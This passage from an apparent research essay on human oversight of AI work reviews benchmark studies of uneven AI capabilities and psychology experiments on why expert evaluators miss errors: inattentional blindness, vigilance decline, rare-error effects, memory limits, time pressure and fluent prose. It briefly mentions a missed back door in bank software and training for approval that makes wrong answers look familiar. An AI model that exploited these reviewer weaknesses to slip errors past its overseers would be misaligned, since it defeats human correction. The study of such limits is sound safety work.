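The reason does affect how long the pattern will last. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis, a method that looks for the few weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the differences between models. The largest component accounted for about half the variance, and good scores on every kind of test raised it. A second component barely stood out from noise. It was high for models that were good at long computer tasks but weak at vision and the hardest mathematics, and the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of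 Anthropic's Claude. (Many models had not taken every test, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with scores from similar models, which may make the data look more orderly than they are.)

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would both produce one large component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each skill separately, and the skills rise together because customers want all of them. The Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models of the time didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

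If AI capabilities rise together because developers spend money on improving all of them, they will continue to do so only while that spending continues. A field with few customers or little training data could fall behind, and past correlations would not predict this.

Benchmarks also leave out much of the work that evaluators see, because they need answers that someone can score. Benchmark scores can therefore rise together without providing much evidence about how well AI makes strategic decisions whose results take a long time to appear. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives such decisions as an example of hard-to-verify work.

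### Ratings from workers in 22 fields

The broadest evidence on open-ended work comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study by MIT's FutureTech group. They took tasks from a US government database of occupations, keeping tasks that a language model might shorten by at least 10%. GPT-5 wrote short, self-contained examples of the tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. The July 2026 version covers 6,648 tasks and about 60,000 ratings.

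Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers scored at least 7. Workers thought 27% were better than an average worker's. Success varied by field, though not enormously.

| Field | Acceptable without edits | Average time for a person (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 |
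| Education and library | 61.0% | 7.5 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 |
| Life, physical and social science | 54.8% | 16.3 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 |

Repair ranks first because the study covers only the written part of each job. AI is expected to be good at computing, but computing ranks low, possibly in part because its tasks were among the longest.

Dividing the gap between two fields' success rates by the rate of progress gives a rough estimate of that gap in years. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues measure progress in log-odds, the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. On that scale, the gap between legal work and repair is about 1.8 times as large as the rise from 60%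 to 70%, or a little over two years of progress. Without legal work, which has only 600 ratings, the gap between the highest and lowest remaining fields is about 1.7 years.

Newer models also improved by similar amounts in most fields, and by nearly the same amount on short tasks as on long ones. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a rising tide, in contrast to crashing waves, where AI goes abruptly from failing to succeeding at a narrow set of tasks.

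METR's results look more like crashing waves. In METR's 2025 data on software and research tasks, making a task ten times as long lowers the log-odds of success by 1.08, compared with 0.27 in the MIT data. Starting from a 60% success rate, a tenfold increase in length would reduce success to 34% on METR's slope and 53% on MIT's.

The slope of success rate against task length affects how suddenly AI improves at a given task. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task AI could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. At that pace, success on a task of fixed length would take about 12 years to rise from 10% to 90% with the MIT slope, but about 3 years with METR's.

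Mertens and colleagues checked several explanations for the disagreement. Dropping METR's shortest tasks hardly changed the METR slope. Errors in workers' estimates of task length could flatten the MIT slope, but a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. They think the kind of task is a more likely explanation, since most of METR's tasks have definite right answers, unlike much ordinary work.

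Human judging could be another reason the MIT slope is flatter than METR's. When a worker overlooks a mistake, the MIT study records a success, so its measure of AI ability depends on how well workers catch mistakes. Suppose true success falls from 60% on short tasks to 34% on tasks ten times as long, as on METR's slope. If workers notice every failure on the short tasks but miss 30% of failures on the long ones, measured success on the long tasks will be about 54%, almost exactly what the MIT slope predicts. Nobody has shown that this happened. If it did, the study would be weaker evidence that oversight is safe from sudden change, because the curve would be smooth partly because workers missed mistakes.

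Differences between fields have the same problem. Legal work may have the lowest success rate because AI is worse at it or because lawyers are stricter judges. The 700-word limit probably made the workers' job easier than real oversight, where a report might run to 60 pages, so the ratings are weak evidence about what happens when AI output gets longer.

### When AI passes people on different skills

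None of these measurements shows when AI passes people in each area, which requires putting people and models on the same scale. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab first added human scores to the single scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single scale could not fit the results, because most people do very well on abstract puzzles and score near chance on specialist science questions, while many models do the opposite.

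A later index, from September 2026, describes each person or model by four abilities, which are weighted separately for each benchmark. A statistical model estimates the abilities and weights together, along with the uncertainty in each. The index includes nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts. Its forecasts extend the trend of the previous year and a half.

| Skill | Typical tests | When AI passes people |
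|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Specialist science questions, FrontierMath | Above every human group, with models ahead since 2023 |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks on a computer | Skilled generalists in summer 2026, committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2 | Average people already, experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
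| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly easy tests | No forecast, because no current model has taken the tests |

On these figures, AI passed experts at science questions about four years before it will pass them at puzzles. But calling the first skill "science" overstates it, because the tests reward broad recall. Even people with chemistry doctorates scored only 43% on one set of chemistry questions, while the best model scored 81%.

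Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark in the index have a score, and the average test-taker has about six. Without further assumptions, the calculation didn't converge on one set of skills, so the index assumes that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last.

Even then, four of the ten runs gave different results. In those four, people's estimated agentic skill is lower, so AI will soon have passed every human group, and their estimated puzzle skill is higher, so AI hasn't yet passed the average person. Both versions fit the scores equally well, but they differ in how much time separates AI passing people at one skill from passing them at the other, which is what matters for timing. In the six majority runs, AI passes experts at agentic work and puzzles within a few months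 of each other, while the gap is longer in the other four.

### A lagging skill that caught up

The puzzle forecast was soon out of date. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In the summer of 2026, it looked like a clear example of jaggedness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at simple two-dimensional games after solving a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

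| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Developer's own setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The March score was the best of any model when the test came out, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). The standard-setup scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

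Much of the original weakness came from the test setup. The Decoder reports that the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. With OpenAI's settings, which kept the reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The developer's own setup is arguably the better guide for oversight, because evaluators receive the work of a whole system, not a bare model. But even on the official setup, the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months.

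People can solve all of these games, so it is more interesting to compare how efficiently people and AI solve them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests on about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill. On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's setup used fewer moves than the median person who finished the level. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it succeeded.

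AI has therefore probably reached expert level on puzzles before the predicted date of spring 2027. This is uncertain because the index has no expert scores for the three tests that define its puzzle skill. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, far above the average person's 60%, and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, level with science and engineering graduates. The expert level is based on the assumption that experts are at least as good as those graduates.

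Other weaknesses remain. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a board-game test that suggested AI struggles to learn from experience. Mowshowitz (2026) tried GPT-6.2 Astra in late November and wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants. That is one reviewer's opinion, but benchmarks that state the task clearly would tend to miss such a weakness.

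Cheaper models still have very uneven capabilities. ARC Prize reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, from October, scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1 and under 3% on ARC-AGI-3. Even if the best models improve at everything together, a hospital that uses a cheap model and a law firm that pays for the best one won't get the same improvement in the same month.

### Rising together and crossing human level together

Suppose two AI skills rise exactly in step, by 14 points a year. Models will rank in the same order on both, so the correlation is perfect. But if people are at 120 points on one skill and 160 on the other, AI will pass them nearly three years apart. Correlations between benchmarks don't measure human performance, so Epoch AI's 0.73 is compatible with AI passing people years apart in different fields, as is the rising tide in the MIT study. Both findings are evidence that AI progress is shared across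 fields, which is necessary for oversight to fail in many of them at once. Neither is evidence that AI started at the same distance from the human limit in each field.

Skills can also pass human level at about the same time even if they improved at different rates. AI's skill at puzzles lagged for years and then caught up within months. If the remaining weaknesses disappear as quickly, the last few skills could pass human level close together, even though the first did so in 2023.

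AI may pass people on different skills years apart and still pass them in different fields at about the same time. A treatment plan and a merger review both need specialist knowledge, long stretches of organised work and some ability to handle an unfamiliar case. Suppose AI passes people on these skills in 2023, 2026 and 2027. If doctors and lawyers can add something until AI is better at all three, their checks could remain useful until 2027 in both fields, because both need the skill on which AI passes people last. If great knowledge can make up for poor organisation, human checks would stop helping sooner in a field that depends mostly on knowledge. The four-skill index assumes that strong skills make up for weak ones. A version without that assumption failed to produce a stable answer, which is weak evidence about benchmarks and hardly any about jobs.

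Human baselines also come from people doing the work themselves. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, experts in the subject score 81%, highly skilled people from other fields score 22%, and the best model in the index scores 95%. These scores don't show whether an expert who gets 81% alone would recognise many of the model's few mistakes or replace its right answers with wrong ones, because nobody in those tests checked anyone else's answers.

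## Experiments on attention, time and working memory in experts

Psychologists have run many experiments on people who check things for a living, especially radiologists, who search medical images for rare signs of disease. These experiments help show how expertise affects each of the limits that all evaluators share. Expertise might remove a limit, raise it, or leave it unchanged. In the threshold model, this means an expert's capacity has no ceiling, a higher ceiling, or the same ceiling as an outsider's. Most of the experiments used images, so they are only indirect evidence about checking a 60-page report.

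### What experts fail to notice

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view while paying attention to something else. In the best-known demonstration, people watch a video and count the passes between basketball players. About half of them don't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists failed to report it, although eye tracking showed that more than half of those twenty had looked straight at it. All 25 participants without medical training also missed it. The radiologists found about 55% of the nodules and the untrained group about 12%, so expertise made a large difference to the search for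 nodules.

It is less clear whether expertise helped people notice the gorilla. In *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of this and 13 other papers, Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out that only four of the 49 people noticed it, which is too few to tell. All four were radiologists, but that would happen about one time in 20 even if expertise made no difference. A larger study in the review hid a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray and tested 699 anaesthetists and trainees. Only 34 reported it, including 2 of the 74 people with more than 15 years' experience and 9 of the 168 with five years or less, so experience didn't appear to help.

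Expertise may help more when the unexpected object matters to the job, though relevance isn't always enough. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. But in another study, 50 radiologists searched for lung nodules in scans, the last of which also showed a large breast mass. Thirty-three missed the mass, and years of experience didn't predict who would notice it.

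*The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) argues that expertise can increase inattentional blindness. Hults and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that novices don't know which parts of an image are unlikely to matter, so they may look at places that an expert skips. An expert's sense of where to look usually helps, but it depends on AI making mistakes in the same places as people do. If an AI system gets a routine unit conversion wrong in a section that human colleagues almost never get wrong, a doctor's experience may lead her to overlook it.

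Experts also notice less when they are busy. Surgeons and surgical trainees watched a video of an operation in which a stray swab was visible at the edge of the picture. Of those who simply watched, 47% noticed the swab, compared with 8% of those who counted the movements of two instruments.

Tools that help with the main task can make people more likely to miss things they aren't looking for. In a small study, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model of a head that contained a loose screw and a misplaced nerve. Of the 17 who used an ordinary display, 12 noticed at least one of these. Of the 15 whose display also outlined the anatomy, only 1 did, although this group steered more accurately. An AI assistant that highlights suspicious passages for a lawyer could similarly make the lawyer more likely to miss problems in the passages it doesn't highlight.

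Employers probably can't solve this problem by hiring cleverer evaluators. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 74 samples that found little connection between standard measures of cognitive ability and noticing unexpected objects. They think training can help by teaching people to expect things that used to surprise them, but it may not help with truly unexpected events. If so, expertise would help people notice known kinds of mistake but not new ones. A new kind of AI error could then get past doctors, lawyers and programmers until someone in each field found the first example.

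### Concentration over a long session

During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. They too detected fewer signals after about half an hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that it is largest when items arrive quickly and observers have to compare each one with a standard held in memory. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes the decline as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although its cause is still disputed.

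The decline is hard to find in at least one kind of expert work. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) studied 360 specialists who examined mammograms (breast X-rays) from more than a million women in England. They worked at their own pace and chose their own breaks. Over sessions of up to 200 women, their rate of finding cancers didn't fall significantly. They also sped up from 74 to 55 seconds per woman and recalled fewer healthy women for further tests, which lowered the overall recall rate from 4.7% to 3.2%.

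These data are compatible with a small decline. By the study's estimate, the odds of finding a cancer fell by 0.2% with each additional five women, which compounds to about 4% over 100 women. A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, found a statistically significant fall of 5% over the first 100 women. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues contrast the two results, but the estimates are close. Both are much less worrying than the wartime findings, and the Norwegian decline could partly reflect when radiologists chose to read difficult cases.

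Neither study included novices, so neither can show that expertise protected the specialists. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues emphasise the task, since a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it, while a radar signal soon disappears. A study of airport baggage screeners supports this explanation. Screeners who worked for up to an hour and could take breaks when they wanted found as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes. But their performance declined with time when images came at a high rate.

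The vigilance decrement may therefore depend more on how an employer organises the checking than on what the evaluator knows. A lawyer who reads an AI-drafted contract at her own pace is like the mammogram readers, while someone in any field who has to approve an AI agent's actions as they arrive is more like a radar operator. If employers in many fields introduced this kind of approval work at the same time, their evaluators would face the same new demand on their attention, even if AI's abilities remained uneven.

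### When errors become rare

As AI gets more accurate, evaluators have fewer errors to find, and people tend to miss a larger share of rare things. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by asking people without special training to search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

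Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether the same thing happens to experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped mammograms from 50 women with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. Even with these extra cases, only about 1% of the women had cancer. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the women had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work.

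To say what changed, it helps to separate two sources of error. An evaluator who flags a faulty item scores a hit, and one who passes it makes a miss. Flagging a sound item is a false alarm. In these terms, the catch rate is the hit rate. Signal detection theory, the usual way to analyse such errors, assumes that every item gives the evaluator some impression of how suspicious it is. Faulty items seem more suspicious on average, but some sound ones seem suspicious too. The errors then depend on two quantities:

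- **Discrimination (d′)** is the distance between the average impressions that faulty and sound items make, in standard deviations. A specialist who can tell them apart better has a higher d′.
- **The criterion** is how suspicious an item has to seem before the evaluator flags it. A stricter criterion produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

Researchers can calculate discrimination from the two rates:

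**d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

Here, z converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For example, z is 0 for a rate of 50% and about 0.84 for 80%.

A stricter criterion, the usual explanation of the prevalence effect, probably explains only part of the radiologists' higher miss rate in normal work. Their false-alarm rate was 20% in normal work and 27% in the laboratory, which is consistent with a stricter criterion, but d′ was also lower in normal work, at about 1.4 compared with 1.8. If only the criterion had changed, the radiologists would have missed about 17% of cancers at a false-alarm rate of 20%, not 30%. People also tend to stop searching sooner when targets are rare, which could lower discrimination. The calculation is uncertain because it relies on only 50 healthy cases in normal work, each read by one radiologist. Evans and colleagues also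 acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a review, reports the same basic pattern in specialists who read cervical cancer tests and in newly trained airport screeners. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals were no better than other people at matching faces to identity cards, including when fakes were rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the effect as particularly stubborn.

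Expertise can still help when errors are rare. In *Hip fracture or not?*, a 2023 experiment on diagnosis, experts adopted a stricter criterion when fractures were rare, while novices did the opposite. But the experts were better at telling fractures from healthy hips at both levels of prevalence, and neither group got better or worse at this as prevalence changed.

In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013) found that experts had an even larger advantage on the rarest targets. Ten radiologists and ten novices searched lung scans for three kinds of abnormality.

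| Abnormality | Share of images | Missed by radiologists | Missed by novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulla, usually harmless | 40% | 4.3% | 6.7% |
| Ground-glass nodule, sometimes early cancer | 8% | 1.7% | 8.7% |
| Cancer | 2% | 1.5% | 11.5% |

Each person saw 40 cancers, so the radiologists missed about 6 out of 400 between them and the novices about 46. Nakashima and colleagues think the radiologists did best on cancers because they knew which abnormalities were dangerous. If the cancers had simply been easier to see, the novices should have found them easier too.

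This conflicts with the mammogram results less than it seems to. Half the images in the lung experiment contained some abnormality, so the radiologists found things constantly, whereas almost every image in breast screening is normal. Nakashima and colleagues also made their task easy enough for novices to do. Knowing that an error would be serious may keep an expert from missing it when other errors are common, but not when nearly everything is correct.

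#### Fewer errors with worse checking

Fewer errors can get through even when evaluators catch a smaller share of them. If an AI system gets 200 of 1,000 items wrong and evaluators catch 80% of the errors, they miss 40. If a better system gets only 10 of 1,000 items wrong and the catch rate falls to 60%, they miss 4.

False alarms complicate this example. Suppose evaluators have a d′ of 2.5 throughout and make a correct item wrong whenever they flag it by mistake. The first two rows below add these false alarms to the example, and the last row shows the result if the evaluators adopt an even stricter criterion.

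| Errors before checking | Catch rate | Errors missed | Correct items spoiled | Errors after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 10 | 60% | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| 10 | 30% | 7 | 1 | 8 |

With a catch rate of 60%, the evaluators do more harm than good, because there are only 10 errors to find and 990 correct items that they could wrongly change. Checking becomes useful again only when their criterion for flagging an error is so strict that they catch less than about 45% of errors. The prevalence effect can therefore delay oversight failure even as it lowers the catch rate. Evans and colleagues make the related point that it is usually wise to be conservative about reporting rare events.

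That is not very reassuring if one of the 7 missed errors is a back door in a bank's software. False alarms also don't always spoil correct work. In breast screening, for example, they lead to more tests, which cause anxiety and cost money but usually correct the mistake. If there are resources to check flagged items a second time, evaluators could keep a looser criterion and catch more errors.

#### Whether rare errors are a shared load

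If AI becomes more accurate in every field, errors become rarer in every field, so the prevalence effect could plausibly burden reviewers in many fields at once. The effect is probably still weak for a lot of ordinary work, since workers in the MIT study of models released up to August 2025 judged that 40% of answers weren't good enough to use without edits. It would get stronger as AI improves, starting in the fields where AI is already most accurate.

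The direction of the prevalence effect may also differ between fields. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people dots on a scale from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the share from the blue half of the scale dropped from 50% to 10%. When people learned after each answer whether it was right, they became more reluctant to call a dot blue, as in the usual prevalence effect, but without feedback they became more willing to. They could tell blue from purple about equally well in all conditions, so the change was mainly in their criterion for calling a dot blue.

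A programmer often finds out within minutes that a supposed bug wasn't one, but someone who checks an AI system's long-term business strategy may never find out that an objection was mistaken. If the result with coloured dots carries over to AI work, then as AI errors become rarer, the programmer would let more of them through, while the strategy checker would start to object to harmless details and make more needless corrections. The strategy checker would be more likely to do net harm. Checking could therefore fail at different times in the two fields, even if errors became rare in both at the same time.

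### How chunking stretches working memory

Cowan (2001) estimated that people can hold only about four items in mind at once when they can't rehearse or group them. But an item can be a chunk, which is a set of details that someone recognises as a single unit. A doctor who recognises a pattern of kidney disease in five blood results may hold them as one chunk, while a lawyer may have to remember five separate numbers.

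Chase and Simon (1973) showed a chess master, a strong club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. On the first attempt, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, all three players did poorly and the master's advantage disappeared. The master remembered more of the real positions because he recognised groups of pieces, known as chunks, not because his short-term memory was four times as large as the beginner's. Random positions had few groups to recognise.

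Later studies found that experts keep some of their advantage on random material. Gobet and Simon (1996) showed that stronger chess players remember random positions slightly better. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined studies from several fields and found a moderate correlation between expertise and memory for random material. They attribute this to the few familiar groups that still occur by chance when pieces are shuffled. Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, note that the importance of chunks is still disputed, although they too found that stronger players' largest chunks were bigger.

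Ericsson and Kintsch (1995) argued that chunks in short-term memory couldn't explain everything experts do. Chess masters who see a position and then do an unrelated task can still remember most of the position, even though the task should have pushed it out of short-term memory. Ericsson and Kintsch proposed that experts have a long-term working memory, meaning that they quickly store new information in long-term memory with cues for retrieving it, so only the cues take up space in short-term memory.

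This skill can be powerful but narrow. In an earlier experiment by Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980), a student practised remembering strings of digits for more than 200 hours. He went from 7 digits to 79, partly by treating groups of digits as running times, which he knew well. When tested on letters instead, he could remember about six.

For oversight, this suggests that the limit on working memory is less fixed than it first appears. Expertise extends it a long way, but only for material in the expert's own field. A doctor who reads about a drug dose on page 41 doesn't need to have kept the kidney result from page 8 in mind. If she knows that the kidneys remove the drug from the body, seeing the dose can remind her of the result. A lawyer reading the same pages would have to remember the kidney result without knowing that it mattered.

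#### Unfamiliar AI work

The advantage could shrink if AI produces work that experts don't recognise. Suppose everyone can hold four chunks in mind, and a doctor's chunks contain five facts each when a treatment plan follows a standard pattern. She can keep 20 facts in mind, while a lawyer who has to remember each fact separately can keep 4. If an AI system combines drugs in a way that no doctor has seen, her chunks might contain only two facts each. She could then keep 8 facts in mind, and her advantage over the lawyer would fall from 16 facts to 4, even though she knows as much medicine as before.

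In the threshold model, this would reduce the specialist margin. If unfamiliar AI work removed the margins in all four example fields at the start, the failure dates would be the same as with the tight ceiling. Checking would then fail sooner in most fields, but still not in all of them at once.

The chess experiments support this idea only indirectly, because random positions make no sense, while a new treatment plan might make sense once a doctor has studied it. Experts could then build new chunks, as the student did with digits. Whether they learned fast enough would depend on how often AI changed its methods. AI systems also learn from human work, and training for human approval encourages them to present results in a form that people recognise. That would let experts keep using the chunks they already have, though it could also make wrong answers look familiar.

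None of these memory experiments used AI work, so it is still only a prediction that specialists will lose some of their advantage when they check it. To test this, researchers could give doctors and lawyers correct and incorrect treatment plans, some using standard approaches and others using valid but unusual ones. If the doctors' advantage in catching errors were much smaller on the unusual plans, that would suggest that unfamiliar AI work can bring experts closer to the limit they share with non-experts. If the advantage stayed the same, doctors would probably be relying on principles that still apply when the pattern is new.

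### Checking against the clock

Experts can do more in the same amount of time. In *Expertise Related Changes in Resting‐State Functional Connectivity Patterns*, gastroenterologists diagnosed 77% of cases correctly and averaged 5.5 seconds per case, while second-year medical students got 62% right and averaged 8.2 seconds. The specialists produced about 8.4 correct diagnoses per minute of answering, compared with 4.5 for the students. This suggests that a specialist can check more in 20 minutes than an outsider can, but neither group had to hurry, so it doesn't show how they would cope with a deadline.

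Nakashima and colleagues' experiment with lung scans is a stricter test, because radiologists and novices alike saw each image for at most one second. The radiologists missed very few cancers and raised false alarms on less than 1% of normal images. Over 2,000 images, the novices' false alarms fell from 9% of normal images to 2%, but practice did not change the share of abnormalities they missed. Since nobody saw the images for longer, the experiment can't show whether a short time limit widens or narrows the gap between the groups.

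Recognising a familiar abnormality takes very little time, but looking something up takes longer. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* had people answer clinical questions, first from their own knowledge with no time limit and then using a medical search system under varying time pressure.

| Time pressure when searching | Correct before searching | Correct after searching |
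|---|---|---|
| Low | 36% | 65% |
| Medium | 35% | 55% |
| High | 31% | 41% |

The search system raised accuracy by 29 percentage points under low time pressure but by only 10 under high pressure. The results don't separate experts from novices, but they suggest that experts may be vulnerable when they have to look up an answer. Experts don't need the search system for errors in an AI report that they recognise immediately, but when they aren't sure, a tight deadline could lower their accuracy much as it would an outsider's.

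Moderate time pressure may not measurably reduce accuracy. *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, a study of nurses in simulated clinical situations, found that time pressure had no significant effect on the share of judgements they got right. It made them more confident about easy cases and less confident about difficult ones. The paper suggests that the pressure may have been too mild to matter and that the nurses adapted by thinking faster.

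A hospital that cut the time for reviewing AI treatment plans could therefore see almost no change in accuracy at first. Doctors would still recognise the errors in routine plans, but they would miss more errors in difficult plans, for which they would normally consult a reference or a colleague. If difficult plans were only 5% of the total, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 40% on those plans would lower overall accuracy by 2 percentage points.

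## Experiments on fluent argument and on training for human approval

A doctor who has no time to look up a drug dose still has to accept or reject the treatment plan, and may judge it partly by how well it reads. A lawyer or programmer in a hurry may do the same. If good writing makes all three miss mistakes, every improvement in AI prose makes checking harder in many fields at once. Two well-known psychology experiments give conflicting evidence on whether expertise protects people from this.

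### Ease as a sign of truth

Processing fluency is how easy information feels to take in. People tend to think claims are truer when they are easier to process, which often makes sense. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* notes that a coherent argument is easier to understand than an incoherent one and may deserve more belief. But repeating a claim also makes it easier to process, and so can printing it in a more readable colour, though neither makes it truer. People usually notice that a claim feels easy to process without noticing why.

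The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, describes when people rely on such cues. Elaboration means thinking through the arguments in a message, and people do it only if they have both the motivation and the ability. When they do, strong arguments persuade them and weak ones mostly don't. People who lack either rely more on surface cues, such as the author's credentials or the length of the message, though most judgements draw on both arguments and cues.

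Petty and Cacioppo (1984) gave students three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam. Students the exam wouldn't affect found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when all were weak. Extra weak arguments didn't further persuade students who expected to take it. Knowledge seems to have a similar effect. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) found that longer messages were more persuasive to people who could recall little about the topic, while people who could recall a lot responded more to the quality of the arguments.

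In the elaboration likelihood model, the doctor judges a medical report better than the lawyer does because she can weigh its arguments. But weighing them takes time, and with 20 minutes for 60 pages, she may have to judge much of the report by its length and polish, as the lawyer would. The model is therefore compatible both with oversight failing in many fields at once and with it failing at different times in different fields. It doesn't specify how much time pressure would cancel the doctor's advantage.

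### Believing repeated falsehoods

People tend to rate a statement they have seen before as truer than a new one, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* describes it as robust in people aged 5 to 80 and for trivia, news headlines, rumours and marketing claims. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people statements up to 27 times and found that participants rated a statement as truer the more often they had seen it.

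Psychologists had mostly assumed that knowledge limits the illusory truth effect, so that reading twice that the Atlantic is the largest ocean would not make anyone believe it. Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, tested this with some statements that most people could judge from general knowledge and others that few people could, then gave participants a multiple-choice test to see what they knew. Repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew better.

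Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how this could happen. Both use three probabilities:

- **K** is the chance that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, and so answers correctly.
- **F** is the chance that a person goes by fluency, and so answers "true".
- **G** is the chance that a person with neither to go on guesses "true".

In the first model, people search their memory and use fluency only if they find nothing. In the second, they use fluency first and search their memory only if fluency hasn't settled the matter. The chance of accepting a false statement is then:

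**Knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]**

**Fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G**

Suppose one person knows nothing about a topic (K = 0) and another retrieves the right answer 80% of the time (K = 0.8). Both guess "true" half the time, and repetition raises F from 0 to 0.2.

| | Accepts a new falsehood | Accepts a repeated falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge, either model | 50% | 60% |
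| Knowledge, used first | 10% | 12% |
| Knowledge, used after fluency | 10% | 28% |

The fluency-first model fitted the data from Fazio and colleagues well, and the knowledge-first model didn't. The paper's title is a little too strong, because knowledge still helps a great deal in the fluency-first model. People who know the topic accept 28% of repeated false statements, compared with 60% for people who don't know it. But repetition reduces the advantage of knowing the topic from 40 percentage points to 32, and if F rose to 1, the advantage would disappear because everybody would accept everything. In the knowledge-first model, repetition increases the advantage to 48 points. If AI prose affects evaluators as repetition does in the fluency-first model, it would reduce specialists' advantage in every field.

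Other researchers have replicated the basic finding. For example, people who accept climate science find climate-sceptical claims more believable after repetition. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, tested the two models in three new experiments that varied the share of true statements. Their results mostly support the idea that repetition makes people worse at telling true statements from false ones. However, if people know different amounts about true and false statements, the results could also mean that repetition only makes them readier to answer "true". An employer might correct that readiness by telling evaluators to be stricter, but this wouldn't restore a lost ability to tell true statements from false ones.

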